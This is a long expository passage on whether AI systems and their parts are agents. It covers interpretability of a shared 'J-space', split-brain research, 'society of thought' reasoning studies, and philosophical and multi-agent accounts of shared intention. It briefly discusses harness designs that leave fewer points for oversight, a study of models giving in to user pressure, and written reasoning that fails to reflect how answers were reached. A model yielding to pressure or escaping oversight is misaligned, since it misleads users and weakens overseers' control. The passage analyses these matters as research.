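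Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found separate modules, and the broadcast they describe happens in one pass through the layers, not in loops as in the brain. In another commentary, Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a set of representations that the model can report and reason with, but inconclusive evidence for a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what happens next. Gurnee and colleagues' method selects patterns for their effects on later words, so it may be less surprising that these patterns have wide effects elsewhere. Neel Nanda reports in his commentary that he replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, so the results are not limited to Anthropic's models.

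Butlin and colleagues also suggest that the results are some evidence of agency, since a model might use the J-space to weigh its options against its goals. In the most relevant experiment, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and included a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The J-space contained "repeat" when the outcome was happy and "switch" when it was sad, and swapping these reversed the model's choice. This shows that the model used an internal plan. But the prompt also instructed the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, and a fixed rule for responding to the words "happy" and "sad" could produce the same choices.

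A workspace is not enough for agency. Hearsay-II's modules shared everything they wrote on the blackboard, but the program would not have adapted if its transcripts had started to have different effects, so it was not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' test. A workspace does not guarantee a stable point of view either. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its J-space at one point in the message contained words such as "pain" and "feels". After that training, the J-space at the same point contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", an assessment the assistant would make. The model therefore had a J-space before that J-space consistently reflected the assistant's perspective.

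### Cutting the channel

Cutting the channel while leaving the modules working would test more directly whether broadcast makes modules into one agent. Surgeons come close to doing this when they cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In everyday life, these *split-brain* patients usually seem much as they did before the surgery.

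In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed that careful experiments could reveal a division in split-brain patients. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, which also mostly controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When the experimenters briefly showed a picture on the left, a patient would say that she had seen nothing, yet her left hand could pick out the matching object by touch.

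In a later experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he explained both choices without mentioning the snow, saying that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked how many minds such a patient has. In *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971), he considered five answers:

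- The only mind belongs to the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere is an automaton. But the right hemisphere can follow instructions and guide a search, which seems too intelligent for an automaton.
- There is one mind in the left hemisphere, plus some isolated conscious states in the right. But the states in the right hemisphere fit together much as the states of a mind do.
- There are two minds. But outside the laboratory, the patient acts like one person.
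- There is one mind with contents from both hemispheres. But it would have two experiences at once without being able to compare them, and Nagel could not make sense of such a mind.
- There is normally one mind, and a second appears during experiments. But the experiments only control what each hemisphere receives, which does not explain how a new mind could appear.

Nagel concluded that split-brain patients have no definite whole number of minds. He also thought that the unity of an ordinary mind might be less absolute than it seems, since it too depends on how well the parts of a brain work together.

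Later evidence complicated the earlier findings. In *Split Brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients. Wherever an object appeared in view, the patients could report its presence and location in words or with either hand. Yet they could not compare two objects shown on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness. But there are other explanations. Deeper connections that surgeons leave intact may carry simple information such as location, each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and one hemisphere may pick up cues from movements the other causes.

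*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) compared patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely with others who had kept part of it. After a complete cut, coordination between the hemispheres broke down widely. With only about a centimetre of fibres left at the back, activity stayed coordinated across the brain, and the usual signs of a split brain were absent. The study included only a handful of patients, and coordinated activity does not by itself show one mind, but the result suggests that even a narrow channel can keep two large sets of modules working together.

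It may be easier to say whether a split-brain patient is one agent than how many minds she has, provided we specify which changes we expect the agent to adapt to. In daily life, her eye movements let both hemispheres see the same things, both hear the same conversation, and they share a body, so a model with one agent will predict her behaviour well. But suppose an experimenter shows only her right hemisphere that a button no longer gives a reward. Her left hand might stop pressing it while she still says that it works, and a model with two agents would then predict her behaviour better. Broadcast unifies an agent by letting its parts respond to the same facts, but a shared body and surroundings can also do this to some extent.

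### A useful fiction or a point of view

The patient's remark about the chicken shed gave a reason that had played no part in choosing the shovel. Dennett thought that people's accounts of themselves are often inventions of this sort. In 1989, he and Nicholas Humphrey compared a person to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties although no termite has a plan for the whole. Describing the colony as if it had someone in charge is useful, and in Dennett's view the self is a similar fiction. The brain produces a running story about an "I" who thinks and decides, while many separate subsystems control what the person does.

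In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) agrees that there is no little person or inner theatre in the brain, but argues that the story can still help control behaviour. In her example, a ship's crew takes instrument readings, and a computer uses them to mark the ship's position on a map of the surrounding waters. The computer then compares routes to a destination and chooses a heading, which the crew carries out before the cycle starts again. No crew member needs to know where the ship is. The map brings their information together and guides what they do, so the ship has a point of view without an inner observer.

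Ismael contrasts the ship with termite colonies and layered robots like Brooks's, which have no map of themselves and their surroundings. A system with such a map can respond to a change in its situation even if its immediate sensations stay the same. For example, if someone carries the cleaning robot to another room, it can update its position on the map and work out new routes to the dock and the dirt. On Ismael's reading of Dennett, a person has such a map and deliberates with it, but the results never reach the systems that control her behaviour. Ismael finds it hard to see why evolution would have produced something that takes so many resources and is useless. She also acknowledges that Dennett elsewhere gives the inner story a real role in self-control.

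One could distinguish the two views by changing the map and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The evidence suggests that the answer varies from task to task. In the language model, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer, but replacing "Spanish" with "French" left its Spanish prose intact. The split-brain patient's explanation came after his choice, so it could not have caused it, but this does not show that plans people make in advance also have no effect on what they do.

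Ismael separates three kinds of unity. A system has *synthetic unity* when it places information from different sources in a common frame, as a detective does when she works out that the bang one witness heard and the flash another saw came from the same event. It has *univocity* when it settles conflicts between its parts and speaks with a single voice, and *dynamical unity* when that voice guides the parts. Broadcast alone provides none of these, because every module could receive the same unrelated facts. Similarly, the Jacobian lens may show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model connects them. The split-brain patient had a single voice, but it did not have access to the information guiding his left hand.

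Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, objects to assuming that a self exists and then asking science to explain it. He argues we should believe in one only if something sufficiently like a self appears in the models that best explain the experimental data. A self-centred map could meet this standard if models that include it predict behaviour better than models with only separate subsystems. Ismael's account doesn't depend on whether we call the result a self, and she says this question interests her little.

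She also gives memory a role in unity. A ship can be steered using only its current position, but someone who makes a promise needs to remember it later, and someone with a long project needs to know which parts they have finished. Dehaene and colleagues point out that conversations do not change a language model's long-term connections, so it cannot carry a commitment from one conversation to the next without an outside record.

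## Several voices in one language model

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reads like a discussion. A model may write down a step, reject it in a sentence that begins with "Wait", and then try something else. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that such models reason well partly because they simulate an exchange between several perspectives. They call this a *society of thought* and mention Minsky as a forerunner. If each perspective were an agent, a single run of a language model would contain a group of agents.

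### Counting perspectives

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are *reasoning models*, which their developers trained by reinforcement learning to think in writing before they respond. The other four are *instruction-tuned* models, which learned to follow requests without this extra training. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, are closely related counterparts of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, respectively.

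Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each reasoning text contained a question followed by its answer, a shift to a new approach, a conflict between two views, or a reconciliation of them. Question-and-answer exchanges were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, and 45.9 points more common in QwQ-32B than in Qwen-2.5-32B. Shifts of approach were 21.3 and 37.8 points more common in the same two comparisons. These figures account for the greater length of reasoning models' texts. DeepSeek-R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems.

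The judge then decided how many perspectives each text contained. It filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective, described that perspective's expertise, and assigned every word of the text to one of the perspectives. In DeepSeek-R1's answer to a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a methodical planner and a disagreeable "critical verifier" that kept questioning earlier assumptions. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred, the judge found seven, one of which objected that a draft added an idea missing from the original. It found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's text.

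Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge could do this reliably by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76 per cent with three, and 69 per cent with four.

The check shows that the judge can usually tell real speakers apart, but every debate had at least two speakers, so it doesn't show whether the judge can recognise one person thinking aloud. Someone working through a problem alone may also say "wait, that can't be right", and the judge might split her into a planner and a verifier. Testing the judge on transcripts of people solving problems alone would show how often it makes this mistake.

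### Strengthening one feature

Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversational text makes a model more accurate. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. From 32,768 features, they picked one that responds to words such as "Oh!" used to express surprise or acknowledgement. About 66 per cent of the passages that activated it were conversational, which put it in the top 1 per cent of features by this measure.

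To strengthen or weaken a feature, the experimenters change the activity h in one layer each time the model writes a token:

h′ = h + s·d,

where d is the feature's direction in the network and s is the strength of the change. They tested this on 1,024 problems from the Countdown game, in which the player must combine some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for instance, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is a solution.

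| Strength s | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

As controls, they strengthened 300 random conversational features and 300 random features of other kinds, testing each on 16 problems. The surprise feature helped much more than either group. The conversational features beat the others by about 4 percentage points, so being conversational seems to explain only a small part of the 28-point gain.

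Another possible explanation is that the model improved because it searched longer and checked more, whether or not the search read like a conversation. In one example from the paper, the task was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model wrote one short paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers not on the list. With the feature strengthened, it tried one combination after another, writing "wait" each time it changed course, until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours, but they did not adjust the accuracies in the table.

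Weakening the feature removed an average of more than one conflict between views per problem, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 percentage points.

### Training with and without dialogue

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown. They gave 90 per cent of the reward for correct answers, 10 per cent for the right format and none for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model asked itself questions and contradicted itself more often. At step 40 it listed possibilities mechanically. By step 120 the judge found two personas in its text, which used the word "we". Attempts to reconcile the conflicting views hardly increased, so the model set its approaches against each other more than it combined them.

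The researchers then prepared some models for this training by having them imitate worked solutions that reached the correct answer. One group imitated dialogues between two, three or four personas, and another imitated a single voice solving the same problems.

| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Single voice first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
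| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

A model that had first imitated Countdown dialogues also learned to recognise false political headlines faster than an unprepared model. On Countdown itself, however, an unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up with the one that had imitated dialogues.

The paper's sample texts differ in more than the number of speakers. The dialogue includes a false start and a correction, while the monologue goes straight to the solution. The group trained on dialogue may therefore have learned to recover from mistakes, which a single voice can also do. A fairer comparison would include the same false starts in the monologue.

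Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe what happens inside a reasoning model as "a community conversation" and say that this structure causally accounts for such models' advantage on hard problems. The original study, by Kim and colleagues including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, is more cautious. Its steering experiment used one small model and one arithmetic game. For the large models, a statistical analysis linked conversational and social behaviour to a little over 20 per cent of the gain in accuracy, but could not rule out other causes. Kim and colleagues also decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

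### Whether a voice is an agent

The perspectives in a reasoning text all have access to the same information, unlike two people in a debate, who can each know things the other does not. The same weights produce every word, and each new word can depend on all the text before it, so whatever the model works out as the "planner" is equally available to it as the "verifier". Shared weights alone would not prevent the perspectives from being separate agents, because two conversations with the same model share weights but can go in quite different directions. Within a single reasoning text, however, the perspectives also share memory, and only the judge's division of the text separates them.

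Judges can disagree about such boundaries. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), two models labelled reasoning texts for signs that another model had given in to pressure from a user. They disagreed on at least one label in 23.2 per cent of cases with a single message and 19.8 per cent of cases with several. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge reading the text. Strengthening the surprise feature activated about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise. But this could mean that the text covered more topics and moods, not that it had more speakers.

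The text may also fail to show how the model reached its answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared models' judgments of sources with and without written reasoning. All four models responded to specious numbers much as they did to plausible ones, and written reasoning did not correct this. A model's written debate about such a source would reveal little about the flaw that decided its judgment. The text probably matters more in Countdown, where the model can write out a calculation and check the result.

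Kenton and colleagues test for agency by checking whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. An experimenter could apply this test to the verifier by telling the model that a separate program will now correct any arithmetic errors. Suppose the verifier then stops checking sums and checks the chemistry instead. The simpler explanation is that the model as a whole has adapted, rather than that the verifier is an agent that wants errors fixed and has noticed that some of its work is no longer needed. The planner has access to the same message, and both perspectives serve the same final answer. In the training experiment, too, the reward depended only on the whole text, so no perspective had a utility of its own.

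The case for calling the verifier a subagent would be stronger if it pursued its goal at the expense of the answer, for example by finding new ways to object after its objections had started to make the answers worse. Kim and colleagues did not look for this behavior. Until someone finds it, saying that the verifier wants to catch errors helps us predict little more than saying that it checks the result after each step, and the verifier is at best a borderline case on Orseau and colleagues' test, like a thermostat.

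The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil propose a stricter test in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024). Under this test, three things always shape an agent's goals and actions: its environment, the range of things it can do, and a history of what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions must change these things in turn. The verifier has no history apart from the text it shares with the planner, and it disappears when the answer is finished, so it fails this test more clearly than the others.

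These perspectives also differ from Lee and colleagues' personas, which are components of a probability distribution, and from workers, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and text.

### Weights, instances and characters

Even if the voices are not agents, the whole system might be one. "The whole system" could mean the weights, a running instance of them, the character the text portrays, or the model together with its *harness*, the program that supplies its tools, memory and control loop.

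Treating the weights as the agent raises a problem, though they seem the natural choice because they have a name and training shaped them. A company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may be arguing for a motion in one and against it in another. If the weights were the agent, that agent would be pursuing both goals at once, and neither conversation would affect the other.

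A running instance avoids this problem, but we need to say what counts as one instance. A server can handle many conversations, and a conversation can move between servers, so the philosopher David Chalmers ties the instance to the conversation and not to the hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the thread of memory that a conversation creates. He calls them *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Much as in Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the belief is real.

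*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives Chalmers's reply to the objection that something spread over many machines isn't a single thing. He compares such a thing to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which runs on computers around the world but still keeps what customers put in it. The comparison shows that a virtual object can be real and persist, but not that it is an agent, since a shopping cart has no goals.

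A better reason to consider the thread an agent is that the thread is what adapts. When a user mentions the robot's swapped motors, the model may adapt in that conversation but not in any other.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and says too little about experience. The objection matters if the question is whether there is anyone to talk to, but none of the tests of agency above requires experience.

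In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. In later work, he treats their conversation as role-play and adds that a model can play a distribution of characters at once. Suppose a user asks an assistant to name its favourite river. The conversation so far may fit both a character who prefers the Danube and one who prefers the Nile. The model's probabilities cover both, and the random choice of the next words determines which one answers. If the user regenerated the reply, she might get the other.

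His *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) also points out that one system will adopt an endless variety of personas if a user prompts it to. A single thread can therefore contain more than one character, as when a user asks for a pirate and later for a nurse. On Chalmers's view, that user has talked to one quasi-agent throughout, and the pirate and the nurse are roles it played.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, interprets our talk about chatbots as make-believe. On such a view, saying that the assistant wants to help is like saying that Sherlock Holmes wants to catch a thief. But when a harness turns a model's text into commands, the text can affect real files, and people may be able to predict what happens to those files from the goals of the character the model portrays. The character can therefore be useful for explaining behaviour, even if it is fictional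 and needs the rest of the system to do anything.

### The model and its harness

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines how this larger system divides control. The name refers to Descartes's separation of mind and body, but the paper uses it only for the division in the software between the trained model and the program that engineers have written around it.

A typical system works in a loop. The harness writes a prompt that contains the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model writes its reasoning and a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again. The harness usually controls which tools are available, what the system keeps in memory, how it recovers from errors and when it stops. The model can take these into account only if the harness includes them in the text.

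In a brain, the circuits that predict what will happen are densely connected with those that control movement, and signals about arousal or the state of the body are always available. In a language-model system, by contrast, the model and the harness are separate, and everything they exchange passes through a narrow channel of words and commands. As a result, a small change to the format of a prompt or the description of a tool can change what the system does, even if the meaning stays the same. A poor harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. When people say that a model pursued a goal for hours, they are therefore describing the model and the harness together.

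The cleaning robot shows why this matters for tests of agency. Suppose a language model steers it, but the harness takes over at 15 per cent charge and drives it to the dock. If the dock stops supplying power, the model may read this in the robot's log and suggest another socket, but the harness will keep driving to the dock. The robot might still change its cleaning route when a brush breaks, because the model controls the route. Whether the system adapts in pursuit of a goal therefore depends on whether the model or the harness makes the relevant decision.

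Designers can move the cut by leaving all action to people and using the model only for advice, or by training a system to handle its own memory, error recovery and stopping. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that the second kind of system will cope better with disturbances but be harder to oversee, because outsiders can inspect or block its decisions at fewer points. It also argues that the cut is already weakening. When developers reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, the model learns when to stop and how to recover, which the harness used to decide. Companies may also increasingly sell the model and harness as one product. The paper bases its arguments on the design of these systems and on earlier research, and reports no new measurements of how far the cut has weakened.

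### The case that they are not yet agents

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply their test to language models and conclude that the models of 2024 had some agent-like qualities but were not agents. They require an agent's behaviour to be *authentic*, meaning that it goes back to what this individual has experienced and learned. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A single-celled organism that moves towards light doesn't qualify, because its response seems to depend only on what kind of organism it is. A model that begins each conversation with the same weights and no memory of earlier ones has a similar problem.

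To remedy this, they propose combining a language model with a 2023 architecture for simulated characters and with modules like Coscientist, a system for scientific research, which amounts to adding a harness. A system that records its past actions and acts differently because of that record comes closer to their standard, even if its weights never change.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They treat language models' occasional irrelevant answers as a sign that the models are not agents, but the split-brain patient who invented a reason for choosing the shovel did not stop being an agent. They also reject the idea that agency comes in degrees. They argue that we trust agents but only rely on machines, and that a system that is not an agent still needs fail-safes. Yet a system that finds its way around obstacles may need fail-safes more than one that does not, whether or not it meets their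 threshold for agency.

Other philosophers look for particular mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If so, "No, actually" in a reasoning text expresses no disagreement, and the society of thought has no members who hold opposing views. But a system without such intentions could still pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

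In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act, which is closer to what the standard theory of action requires. Dispositions are hard to establish in a system that changes persona when a user asks, or behaves differently when an engineer rewrites a tool description. One could test for them by giving a model the same goal under many personas and harnesses. The goal would belong to the model if the model kept pursuing it under all of them, and otherwise to the persona or the harness.

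## Shared intentions and joint commitment

Unlike the perspectives in one reasoning text, two people lifting a table have separate memories and plans, and either can let go. Suppose Maya and Tom each want to free a rug from under a table, and by chance they lift opposite ends at the same moment. Their arms may move exactly as they would if they had agreed to carry the table to the next room. But an agreement would matter if something went wrong, because Tom would slow down when Maya stumbled, and she could complain if he left.

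The philosopher John Searle made the same point with an example set in a park. When it starts to rain, everyone runs to the same shelter to keep dry. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. Searle held that they act together only in the performance, and that the difference lies in their intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, much of the later debate is about what kind of intention each participant needs and how those intentions must be related.

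### Searle's "we intend"

In 1988, Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to explain joint action in terms of ordinary intentions. On their account, Maya takes part in carrying the table if she intends to do her part, believes that the two of them can succeed, and believes that they mutually believe this. Searle replied with the example of business graduates who have read Adam Smith on the invisible hand. Each intends to do her part in helping humanity by pursuing her own interests, and expects the others to do the same. The graduates meet the conditions, but they are not cooperating. The account also seems to count many Nash equilibria as joint actions. For example, drivers keep to the right because everyone else does, and they have suitable intentions and beliefs about one another, but we would not ordinarily call them a team.

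Requiring Maya to intend her part in a *joint* action would make the account circular, because joint action is what it was meant to explain. Searle concluded that "we intend" is a basic kind of intention. Maya lifts her end because she intends something she would express as "we are carrying the table". This intention is in her own mind, and Searle rejected the idea that the pair also has a mind. A man who thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car has such an intention even if the stranger is only stretching her calves against it.

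But two people don't share an intention just because each of them thinks "we". Maya may intend that "we" take the table to the kitchen while Tom intends that "we" take it to the garage. Searle doesn't say how their intentions have to fit together.

### Bratman's meshing plans

Michael Bratman's answer needs no special kind of intention. He changes what an ordinary intention is about, from "I lift my end" to "we carry the table". In simplified form, Maya and Tom share an intention to carry the table if

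- each intends that they carry it;
- each intends that they do so because of both people's intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh;
- they mutually believe all this.

Subplans mesh if the two people can carry out all of them together. Maya's plan to use the left-hand door meshes with Tom's plan to go slowly, but it would not mesh with a plan to use the right-hand door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman does not require motives to mesh, so members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

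This also explains why Maya ought to take account of Tom's plans. A rational person avoids plans that conflict with her own intentions. Maya intends that the two of them act partly on Tom's plans, so a plan of hers that blocked his would conflict with that intention.

David Velleman objected that people can intend only what they can settle. Whether Maya and Tom carry the table is partly up to Tom, so it is unclear how Maya can intend it. Velleman proposes that each intends to carry the table on condition that the other does too. A worry is that doing nothing fits these conditional intentions as well as lifting does. Bratman replies that Maya can intend the whole activity if she can reasonably predict that Tom will do his part, much as someone can intend to dry her washing outdoors if she can predict sunshine. Predicting Tom's help doesn't make it any less voluntary, though it may seem cold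 to treat a partner like the weather.

Others say Maya intends only her own part. But if her part is just to hold up one end and walk, she could do it while trying to trip Tom. Another proposal defines the intention as one reached through team reasoning, in which each person asks what "we" should do.

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. The account covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Smith (2014) notes that Bratman's 2014 book also leaves out groups within a legal institution and groups whose members change.

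### A partner who walks off

Halfway down the hall, Tom gets bored, sets down his end and walks away without a word.

On Searle's account, Tom no longer has his we-intention, and Maya keeps hers until she notices that he has gone. This describes each person's state of mind but doesn't explain why Tom should have said anything.

On Bratman's account, the shared intention ended when Tom gave up his half of it. Tom probably wronged Maya, because he had deliberately led her to rely on him. Bratman explains this with a moral principle from Thomas Scanlon's work on promises. But Bratman thinks people can share an intention without any such obligation. In his example, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together, even though the pillager has no right to demand that the plunderer work harder.

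Margaret Gilbert thinks the obligation is part of what acting together is. People create a *joint commitment* when each of them openly expresses readiness, and they can only end it together. So Tom is still committed after he leaves, and Maya can call him back. In Gilbert's own example, Jack and Sue are out walking, and Sue is entitled to rebuke Jack for going so fast that she can't keep up. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that this kind of obligation is a problem for any account that builds shared intentions from personal ones. In the case of the raiders, she thinks the plunderer does have an obligation to the pillager, but not of the usual moral kind. She says even people whose partners forced them to join have this kind of obligation.

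Tuomela later gave up his early account. In his theory of the *we-mode*, participants act for a reason that belongs to the group and that they all share. On this view, Tom's reason for leaving matters most. If he put down the table to prop open a door, he was still acting for the group's reason, but if he left out of boredom, he was acting for a private one. This explains why Maya would forgive him for leaving to prop open the door but not for leaving because he was bored. However, the legislators from rival parties seem to act together without a shared reason of this kind.

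Gilbert's account best explains why Maya, and not a passer-by, may complain to Tom or release him from the commitment. But it is too strict if Tom has hurt his back, because he would still need Maya's agreement to stop. It also takes joint commitment as basic, so critics ask whether it explains the obligation or just renames it. And if expressing readiness to each other is already something people do together, the account is circular. Abraham Roth suggests a weaker rule, under which one participant may revise or drop the plan when circumstances change, and the others must accept this unless they think he has made a mistake. This rule lets Tom stop because of his back but not because he is bored, which seems closer to ordinary practice.

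### Joint persistent goals

Computer scientists needed an account precise enough to guide the design of a program. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers, A and B, where A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in their agreement stops him from speeding away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may think that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

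A definition of joint commitment has a problem if it treats the drivers as one agent that keeps its goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it or never will. If A alone finds out that the goal is impossible, he can't go on pursuing it. The drivers then no longer have a mutual goal, although they don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible, so the definition implies that they were never committed.

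Levesque and colleagues solve this by asking each member to keep something weaker. A member has a *weak goal* to achieve p if one of these is true:

- she believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true;
- she believes that p is true and wants to make this mutually believed;
- she believes that p will never be true and wants to make this mutually believed.

The members have a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p, for a reason q, if

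MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(never p) ∨ MB(¬q)].

MB stands for mutual belief. MG(p) means that the agents mutually believe that each wants p, and WMG(p) means that they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal. In words, they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it, and each keeps p as at least a weak goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A *joint intention* is the agents' joint persistent goal to do something together while mutually believing that they are doing it.

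Levesque and colleagues prove that each member then also has p as an individual goal, which she keeps until she believes it is achieved or impossible. A joint commitment can therefore move individuals to act without being just the sum of their intentions. They also prove that a member who privately learns that p is achieved or impossible remains committed to making this mutually believed, which usually means telling the others. For example, if B recognises his own street, he has to signal to A before he turns off.

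If Tom discovers that the table is too wide for the door, he must therefore stop trying and tell Maya. Boredom releases him only if it makes q false, as it could if q were "we both still feel like doing this", and only once they mutually believe that q is false. If he leaves in silence, the definition implies that he and Maya never had a joint persistent goal, because each must keep at least a weak goal until they mutually believe that one of the three conditions holds. For Gilbert, the commitment was real and Tom broke it. The formal theory is a good specification for a partner who will not walk off, but it cannot describe a broken commitment.

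### Shared plans for a dinner

A joint goal doesn't tell the members how to divide up the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use the example of Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a *SharedPlan*, they need

- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of actions that together make up the dinner;
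- individual intentions that they make the dinner and that each other's steps succeed;
- individual or shared plans for the steps.

The model distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Kate does not intend to make the lasagna, but she intends that Dan succeed in making it. If they both need the same pan, she has a reason to talk to him about it. She doesn't need to know his lasagna recipe, but they must agree on the details of the dessert. Most SharedPlans are partial. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs but not how to make them. Grosz and Kraus say their model has the features Bratman required in 1992 for a shared cooperative activity.

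### Helicopters that waited for ever

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe combined ideas from both theories in a program he named STEAM. He had been working on simulated companies of up to eight attack helicopters for military training, with a separate program piloting each helicopter. At first, the pilots coordinated using special rules for particular situations. This worked with two or three pilots, but larger teams and more complex missions in 1995 and 1996 led to failures that nobody had planned for.

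| What went wrong | How STEAM deals with it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, abandoning the company | The commander must make it mutually believed that the fight is over |
| The only scout crashed, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The company infers that the scouting has failed and returns to base |
| The orders gave nobody the job of scouting, so the company waited | Another part of the company takes over the job |
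| One pilot processed its orders early and left without the others | Nobody starts until the team has a joint commitment |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour | The pilot must tell the others that the detour is irrelevant |

In STEAM, the leader asks the members to commit to a joint step, and the commitment begins when all have confirmed. The team then forms further commitments for smaller steps, down to those that one pilot does alone. The resulting hierarchy is much like a SharedPlan. Each pilot keeps its own record of what the team mutually believes. The program also specifies how a joint step depends on its members. Scouting fails if either the scouts or the waiting helicopters cannot do their part, but an attack can continue as long as one helicopter can shoot.

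To avoid sending too many messages, a STEAM pilot weighs the chance that its teammates don't already know something, and the harm a misunderstanding would do, against the burden of sending a message. Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. The cautious team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team, and with more than six attack helicopters it could not run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle. In a second simulation, with transport helicopters, the reckless team managed with only one or two messages, but it failed when the transports arrived late at the meeting point.

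All 283 of STEAM's rules worked for the transport helicopters, which needed no new coordination rules. A simulated football team used only 110 of them, because its players were bad at recognising what others were doing. STEAM teams also took part in about ten military exercises, and expert pilots reviewed them favourably. Tambe estimates that the old approach would have needed at least 51 special rules for attack helicopters, with three for each of 17 joint steps (to request, confirm and end it), not counting rules about when to stay silent.

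The evidence for general rules of teamwork is good but limited. STEAM avoided the failures in the table, but its designer already knew about them, and the cautious and reckless teams are extreme comparisons. STEAM's reuse in the transport simulation is more convincing, although that task is also a helicopter mission in the same simulator.

### Two generals and a messenger

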